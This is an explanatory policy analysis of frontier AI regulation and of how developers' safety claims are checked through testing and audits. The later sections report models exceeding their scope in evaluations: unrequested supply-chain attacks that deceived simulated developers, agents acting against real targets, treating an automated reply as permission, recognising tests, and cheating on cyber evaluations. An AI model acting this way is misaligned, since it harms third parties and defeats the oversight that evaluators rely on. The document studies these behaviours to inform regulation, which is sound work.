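Efficiency gains gradually undermine a fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log *r* years. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The table below shows how much compute an ability that needed exactly 10²⁵ FLOP at that time would need sixteen months later.

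| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

These rates are rough estimates. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given score at predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold fall each year. The paper's range of five to fourteen months implies an annual fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. A sixfold fall is slightly above that range, though progress may have sped up since 2023. The compute needed for a given level of skill at hacking or biology may also fall at a different rate from that for predicting text.

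A model can gain some abilities with little extra training compute. A company can train a small model on a large model's answers, or let a finished model work longer on each problem.

Meanwhile, frontier training runs keep growing, so more ordinary models pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Whether to lower or raise the threshold depends on the purpose of the law. If the law is meant to cover every model that could help someone make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, and it will eventually reach universities and small firms. It should rise with the frontier if the law is meant to cover the developers who will meet new dangers first. This second aim fits the current laws better, because they mostly require developers to look for dangers that nobody has seen yet. But a rising threshold leaves other laws to deal with dangerous abilities that have already spread to models below it.

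The European Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. California's legislature has to amend SB 53 to change the state's threshold, and the state's technology department advises it each year.

### Revenue and tested ability

SB 53 adds a revenue test. Every developer above 10²⁶ FLOP has some duties, but only those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must write a safety framework. A draft bill in the US House of Representatives used the same figure in June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

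The revenue test spares start-ups the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor sign of danger. Anthropic was already a leading developer in 2025, but its 2024 revenue was only $386 million, so it would have escaped SB 53's main duties if the law had applied a year earlier. A developer that is funded by investors or gives its weights away could train a frontier model without selling anything. A test based on spending would cover both kinds of developer. New York's legislature originally passed such a test, set at $100 million of compute, but the final version of the state's law uses revenue.

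Tested ability would be the most direct measure, since people worry about what the model can do. But somebody has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law applies, and a developer that wants to avoid the law has a reason to test badly. Tests also go out of date, so a legislature would have to keep choosing new ones.

The AI Act combines the approaches. A model trained with compute above a threshold is presumed to fall under the safety rules, though its developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its test results, number of users and other criteria, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to candidates. This seems the best of the existing designs, because compute is easy to measure and settles most cases, and officials can correct the mistakes. However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose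 models, so it could not designate a specialised biological model like AlphaFold 2, however dangerous it was. SB 53 has the same gap.

### Outcomes, practices or the company's own plan

A legislature also has to decide what to demand of the developers it covers. It could require an outcome, for example that no model give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer can then choose its own methods, but the regulator has to measure whether a model's help is substantial, and might learn only after an attack that the developer had failed to meet the requirement.

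Prescribed practices are easier to check. If a law requires a particular test before release or a particular way of storing weights, an inspector can see whether the developer complied. But a test that was demanding when the legislature chose it may be useless a year later, and a developer that has passed it has little legal reason to investigate further.

The American state laws mostly rely on a safety framework that the developer writes, publishes and then has to follow. In it, the developer typically explains which abilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them, what protections it will add at each level of danger and who in the company decides. The state can punish a developer for breaking its own rules, but has little power to object if those rules are weak.

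| Instrument | Main safety duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the model against theft; keep technical documentation; report serious incidents | Since 2 August 2025 for new models, and from 2 August 2027 for models already on sale by then; the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026 |
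| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Write a framework with defined levels of risk; send the AI Office a report on each model; go ahead only if the risks are acceptable under the framework | Published 10 July 2025; voluntary, as a way to show compliance with the act |
| California, SB 53 | Write, publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; send the state summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models; report critical incidents | Since 1 January 2026 |
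| New York, RAISE Act | Framework, publication and incident duties close to California's; register with a new state office | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework and incident duties similar to California's, plus safety audits | Enacted in 2026 |

The European duties give the regulator more power than the Californian ones, though the two look similar on paper. The AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can find that a developer did too little even if it followed its own framework. California could punish a developer only for departing from its framework, omitting something the law requires the framework to cover, or making false statements about risk.

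The laws also differ in the harms they address. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a mass-casualty weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The June draft in Congress used much the same definition. The European code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. A model that was extremely good at political persuasion could therefore pose a risk covered by the European code but not by SB 53.

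California requires large developers to send its emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, including models that have not been released to the public.

### Who signed the European code

The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. No major Chinese developer signed.

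Meta is still bound by the AI Act even though it refused to sign the code. A developer that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the same duties, and the Commission has indicated that such companies can expect more requests for information. In effect, developers that sign make more specific promises and get an easier relationship with the regulator. Most of the large American companies signed while the Commission's power to fine them was still a year away.

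### The White House accord

The newest federal standard in the United States is a one-page document with no legal force. President Trump and executives of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* gives its full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Some reports use only the second half of the title, which makes it look like a separate agreement.

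The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord in person, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The White House's December list has SpaceX instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

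Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator will also check it, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories added that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

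Trump called the accord "morally binding", but, as National Law Review points out, it imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. It also doesn't say who counts as an independent auditor or require anyone to publish the auditor's findings. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that President Biden had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, when the models were much weaker.

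The September text contained no dates. Members of the Super Intelligence Force and the six companies agreed on some on 3 December, according to CNA:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance with the accord.

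Oddly, the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors would presumably check. The parties also have not fully defined the "critical areas" around which the controls are supposed to monitor models, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Semafor.

The accord may still have some indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, and a company that publicly promises an audit but never commissions one might be doing that. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes this as a way to make a voluntary scheme partly enforceable. The December deadlines matter more than they appear to, because the FTC could easily prove that a company had hired no auditor by December 31 but would struggle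 to prove in court that its controls were not "robust".

Cato, a libertarian think tank, likes the accord's flexibility but worries that it sets out the companies' duties without limiting the government's response. Nobody knows which agency would decide whether controls are robust, or whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution. That leaves the executive branch free to punish a company it dislikes, perhaps as severely as the June order against Anthropic's models.

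A developer that never signed the accord made no promise that the FTC could accuse it of breaking. Courts might eventually treat the accord as the standard of care expected of any developer, but somebody would have to bring a case first, as Cato notes. The companies that did sign risk antitrust claims because they are competitors who agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Plaintiffs have already sued some of them for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring.

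### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

The Super Intelligence Force manages the accord for the White House. According to Stan, it has no statutory authority and no budget. It rests on the president's 4 October announcement and a charter it adopted at its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) says that adopting the charter gave the force 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. The deadline would then be 12 February 2027.

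The White House has published little about the charter. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force must report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. It will also consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. At its first meeting, the Force agreed to commission a risk report from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules. Its chair, Jay Clayton, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord.

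None of this lets the Force write a binding standard, fine a developer or stop a release, but its leaders can use their own agencies' powers. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair, also chairs the FTC, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Scott Kupor, another vice chair, told CNBC that the Force was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

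Kupor plans to draw standards for developers from existing criminal and civil law, working with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which avoids waiting for Congress. But legal experts cited in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI* warn that legislators did not write product-liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. Anti-hacking law, for example, usually depends on what a person intended, and it is unclear whose intention counts when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack. Existing law also mostly applies after harm is done, whereas a safety framework is supposed to prevent it.

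The executive order of 29 September doesn't fill the gap, because it places no duties on developers. According to Gulf News, it changed the government's vocabulary and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" to Congress, and until then it uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. A new definition could matter if Congress later attached duties to it.

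### Should companies write their own rules?

The best defence of company-written frameworks is that legislators don't yet know what to require. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls this an "evidence dilemma". A legislature that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to resolve this dilemma by having the companies, which have most of the expertise, design and publish their own precautions. The state then checks the companies' claims and learns which precautions would be worth making compulsory.

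Part of the argument for company-written frameworks is that a company can revise one in weeks. A detailed rulebook from 2025 could easily have missed what happened in the year after SB 53 passed, when models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. National Law Review makes a similar point about the accord, that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests will probably stay useful longer than instructions for building a model.

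But the evidence is useful only if somebody can compare it. Anthropic has called its danger levels "AI Safety Levels", OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical", and Google uses "Critical Capability Levels". The companies also measure different abilities and use different tests. An official who reads all three frameworks will learn what each company worries about, but not which has the safest model. According to Ziosi, one of the main decisions still to make is how much detail California expects in a framework. Common danger levels would be a good place to start, and companies could still choose their own protections.

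Worse, a company can weaken its own rules. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, promised to pause the training of more powerful models if their abilities outpaced the company's safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

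SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks by then, but it did not prevent the change, because it lets developers alter their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. It also lets developers decide which of their promises go into the framework. Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so the pause pledge probably never had legal force there. Punishing companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to leave the ambitious ones out of the legal document.

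The European code is stricter than the White House accord, which contains no promise to pause. Signatories to the code, including Anthropic, agree to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. But each signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable", subject to the AI Office's view of whether they are adequate.

Anthropic's decision has a reasonable defence. If one developer stops and its competitors carry on, the world may get the same dangerous model slightly later from a less careful company. OpenAI has reasoned similarly, and since April 2025 its framework has allowed it to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. This reasoning supports a binding rule better than a voluntary one, because a company that would pause if its competitors had to do the same needs a government to impose that requirement.

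A binding rule would also have drawbacks. A pause rule that covered only California or only Europe would not solve the competitive problem, and even a national rule would not cover Chinese developers. A legislature could also set the wrong danger level and stop harmless work for months. These are good reasons to keep the compulsory requirements few. A statute could set common danger levels and a short list of minimum protections, and require developers to get the regulator's agreement before weakening their frameworks in those areas. Developers could still strengthen their frameworks at any time. None of the American laws in the table does this, and the Anthropic case suggests that this is their most important omission.

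### Washington's attempt to displace state laws

Almost all binding duties on American frontier developers come from the states, so it matters a great deal whether federal law preempts, or displaces, state law. Congress can preempt state laws by statute. An agency can do so only with authority from Congress, and a president cannot do so by executive order alone.

The administration and its allies in Congress have repeatedly tried to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By March 2026 Republicans had failed twice to attach preemption to unrelated legislation and were planning to add it to a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of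 State AI*.

Trump, meanwhile, signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it he told the Justice Department to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The task force started in January, but the Commerce Department, which had 90 days under the order to identify the offending laws, had still not done so by May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

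In March the White House published a proposal for Congress. States could still make rules on fraud, child protection, the siting of data centres and their own purchases of AI, but they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). That would remove most of SB 53 and the laws modelled on it.

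The FTC tried another approach in July, when it sought comments on a policy statement under which a state law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state laws this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group's argument looks strong as long as Congress has not created a federal scheme that state laws could conflict with.

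Pressure can work without a court victory, however. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and in May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one that is mostly about notices. The original law was not aimed specifically at frontier developers, but other legislatures will have noticed what happened to it.

The most serious bills in Congress would impose federal duties on AI developers in exchange for preempting state laws. The June draft, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to regular audits. It would also have given CAISI $300 million over three years and frozen state laws on AI development for the same period. On 23 July, the two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that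 train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, although the word "new" could be read to mean that existing duties would survive.

The November elections changed the negotiations over the bill. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would narrow the bill's preemption clause so that it overrides only weaker state laws and lets states keep stricter ones. Obernolte has not agreed to this, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

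Industry objects that a federal floor would leave differing state laws in place. A company operating in all 50 states would still have to follow the strictest rule on each subject, which might come from a different state each time. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of particular states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a fair point about AI rules in general, but it applies less to frontier laws, which exempt small companies from most duties. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, but that figure is mostly extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption and depends on the association's own assumptions.

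Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposed even a temporary freeze at the same panel, arguing that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. That division makes sense in principle, since an accident with a frontier model in California could hurt people anywhere. But if Congress displaced the state laws before it had a working federal system, developers would have fewer duties than they have now. A federal floor avoids this problem, though somebody would have to settle questions such as whether a state law with stricter audits but narrower coverage is more protective than the federal one.

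As of early December 2026, the state laws remain in place and Trahan has not released the full text of her new version. The new Congress meets in January. Neither Democratic majority is big enough to override a presidential veto, so a federal floor needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

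## Checking developers' claims through testing and audits

Developers write their own safety frameworks and model reports, so someone outside the company has to check them. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and the state checks their claims. This approach, known as "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that the working group considered third-party risk assessments essential. But SB 53 does not require an independent audit.

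In the Carnegie report of November 2026, Ziosi and twelve co-authors treat the checking of developers' claims as unfinished. They want California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment organisations, and they list choices officials still have to make, such as which companies to cover and how to sort incoming information about incidents. Officials must also decide how much a verifier may see, which is perhaps the hardest choice.

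### What a verifier needs

A verifier can test the model, audit the company or do both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as rigorous third-party verification that relies on deep, secure access to non-public information. By that standard even the best current assessments fall short, because the assessors see too little that the company hasn't already chosen to publish. Each kind of access helps with a different sort of claim:

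| What the verifier gets | A claim it can test | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The model before release | "We fixed the problems before launch" | Flaws that remain while the developer can still delay |
| A version without safeguards | "The model cannot do this" | That the model can do it, and a filter was blocking it |
| Internal records | "Our tests found few problems" | Bad results that the developer left out |
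| Staff interviews | "We followed our framework" | Skipped steps and overruled objections that nobody wrote down |
| Time | "No dangerous ability appeared" | Abilities that appear only after many attempts |
| Freedom to publish | "Outside experts tested the model" | What the experts concluded |

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, after OpenAI gave it early access. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws and at first thought attackers could not use them. After more analysis, it combined them with another weakness into an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). With a week less for testing, CAISI might have reported that the product was safe.

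Test results depend on computing power as well as time. Evaluators usually cap how much compute an AI agent may use on a task, and AISI found that raising the cap changes which tasks the agent can solve. A developer that wants a reassuring result could set a low cap.

### Voluntary testing by CAISI and AISI

Both institutes test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. AISI has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and works with OpenAI and Anthropic. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can test the model without the developer's permission. In July 2026 the institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

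Under the voluntary arrangement, engineers who have agreed to a test will explain how their system works, which saves the testers weeks, and they have less reason to consult a lawyer before answering questions. But the developer decides who gets access. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations". A tester that wants to be selected again may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings.

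Testing can also cause harm. In a routine 2026 exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks, and AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had switched off the blocking software on OpenAI's model and given the agents live internet access so they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the simulated targets but did not specify how the agents could use the internet. AISI disclosed the incident and has since changed its security. A government that asks for models without safeguards needs to contain them at least as well as the developer does, which AISI failed to do in this exercise.

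### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's best-known result of 2026 came from a test run entirely in simulation. AISI gave a pre-release version of Astra a cybersecurity task and watched whether the model attacked targets outside the task. It was looking for supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous activity, were off.

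Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Nobody had asked for these attacks, which included deceiving simulated software developers. AISI then gave Astra clearer instructions that limited the task to named systems inside the test environment. Astra still completed attacks on outside targets, but only occasionally, so unclear instructions probably explain only part of the 29.2%.

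Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A human supervisor might have said no, and the test doesn't show how often Astra would have obeyed a refusal.

A regulator could learn from this test that the behaviour was not going away by itself, because the newest model did worse than its predecessors. The rates also matter more than they seem to, because companies run agents many times. If runs were independent, a rate of 29.2% would produce at least one completed attack in ten runs about 97% of the time, and even Sol's 6.3% would do so about 48% of the time.

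The result also contrasts with OpenAI's more favourable account of the model. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* makes a similar claim about browsing and office work. Both sets of results can be true, since a model may behave better at ordinary work but worse when given a hacking task. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement omitted the outside findings, so its readers would have seen only the favourable results. The longer system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, did describe the outside findings.

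A regulator could not use the test to estimate how often the released product would attack anyone, because AISI tested an earlier version without the classifiers OpenAI designed to stop such attacks. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, meaning that Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were fake and acted differently. This could bias the result in either direction, since a model might behave well because it suspects a test, or attack more freely because it has concluded that no real person will be hurt. AISI said only that it was "possible" that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The result would be weak grounds for banning a model, but it would give a regulator good reason to demand OpenAI's own records of how Astra behaves in use.

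### The pre-release review under Executive Order 14409

The White House tried to make early access more regular through an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to set up two things.

One is a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests for advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The other is a voluntary framework, which would work like this:

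1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development meets the designation.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The text places this review of up to 30 days before release to the trusted partners, although press accounts often describe it as coming before public release. If the government had the model for the full 30 days and the partners then had it for a month, the government would first see it two months before the public did. But because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that gave the government access for only one afternoon would still be within the framework.

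The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, which is a serious weakness in a scheme meant to find dangerous models. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model. The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance, so a developer can ignore a bad result.

Developers may still find it hard to refuse. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a different government directive, giving its competitors a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the framework could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. In a note from the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026),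 Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, says that industry fears this outcome.

### The European Commission's powers

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the technical documentation that a developer must keep and any other information needed to judge compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of its request and set a deadline. It can fine a developer for refusing or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, so Article 91 is also useful for checking claims that may leave something out.

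Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model directly, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The office can do this if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. It can require access through the developer's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk. The American arrangements all lack a way to turn an evaluation's findings into a duty for the developer.

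The powers are weaker before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, so officials may hear about it during training. But the developer doesn't have to wait for an evaluation before releasing the model. The code of practice partly fills this gap, because signatories agree to bring in independent external evaluators for most new models. However, qualified evaluators are scarce, and a signatory that searches early and finds none can go ahead without them.

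### Private audits and embedded evaluators

Illinois is the only American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York has such a rule.

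The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, requires an auditor to check whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and transparency, describe any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

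The audit covers paperwork and procedure, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had fully complied with a weak framework. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The text doesn't mention interviewing staff or running the model. The developer can also require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and take no copies. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it would slow down anyone comparing thousands of test results.

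John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, said nothing in an early version of the Illinois bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments then added competence requirements. TechNet, a trade group, still objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements about safety. Auditors would have to make some such judgements, but less often than TechNet suggests, because most of the audit compares what a company did with what it had promised.

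California has approached the problem from the other end. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire any:

- SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risk. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says expressly that no developer has to engage one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case, which gives developers some reason to buy one.
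- AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody outside the registry may sell audits of compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor.

Illinois will require audits a year before California has a register of auditors, and Illinois has no register of its own. It would make sense for Illinois to accept only auditors that California has designated or registered.

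Some companies have offered to do more than any of these laws require. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator on site during training could see failed test results before anyone revised them, and could ask an engineer about them the same day. Embedded evaluators would have most of the access listed in the table above.

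The value of placing an outside evaluator inside a company depends on the contract. An evaluator whom the company selects, pays and can dismiss is close to being a consultant. The arrangement would be much stronger if an outside body appointed the evaluator, if the evaluator could report serious concerns directly to a regulator, and if the company had to give public reasons for ending the appointment. People who share an office with a team for a year also tend to adopt its views. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each new one would have to be taught how everything works.

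### When the developer pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a developer for future fees has a reason to be lenient. Illinois forbids tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for the regulator to assign the auditors than for each developer to choose and pay its own. The usual defense of letting developers pay their auditors is that listed companies have always paid their own accountants. But that system failed badly at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Congress then created a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. AI auditing has no such inspector yet, though California's agency could grow into one. A regulator might choose auditors badly or take too long, but that seems a smaller risk than letting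 the company choose.

Money is only part of the problem, because few people can do this work. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but an auditor who hopes to work at a frontier developer may not want to upset one. AB 1405 bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, and the legislature should have kept that rule.

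### Rushed tests

Developers compete to release models quickly, and a tester who gets access a few days before launch can do little more than run existing tests. The time testers need depends on whether a suitable test already exists. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the median run took about 15 hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Thirty days would therefore be ample time to run such a test but far too little to design one.

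Even a test with months of preparation can go wrong. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's admission that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The result still shows great skill, but it is weaker evidence that the models can get into a network from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

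GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when AISI published its findings. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested an earlier version and that the released one had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. The reply may well be right, but customers had to take OpenAI's word for it. Testers should get access during training and again to the final version, so they can run a short test to see what has changed. A fixed waiting period before release would cost a developer some sales, so the case for one is strongest when a model has done something new and alarming in earlier tests.

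### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can behave better in tests than in use, as diesel engines did when car makers programmed them to run cleanly only in the laboratory. With AI, this can happen without anyone intending it. In one experiment, AISI put an AI agent in a closed environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. AISI also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

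More realistic tests help, but they get harder to build as models improve. Testers can also vary the clues that a model is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes, as AISI did when it rewrote Astra's instructions. The best evidence probably comes from records of real use, because a model doing real work has no test to recognise. Only the developer holds most of those records, so the risk that models recognise tests strengthens the case for giving outsiders access to them.

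AISI recommends building tests from past incidents, and its Astra evaluation suggests that the method works. AISI concedes that it can miss new kinds of failure, and calls finding those an "urgent and open technical question".

### Secret thresholds and the case for secrecy

Under the June order, the NSA decides in secret how capable a model must be before the government takes an interest. Developers can't plan for a threshold they don't know, and the public can't tell whether officials moved it to spare a favoured company or burden a disfavoured one. The administration's delay in releasing even the unclassified framework has made this concern harder to dismiss.

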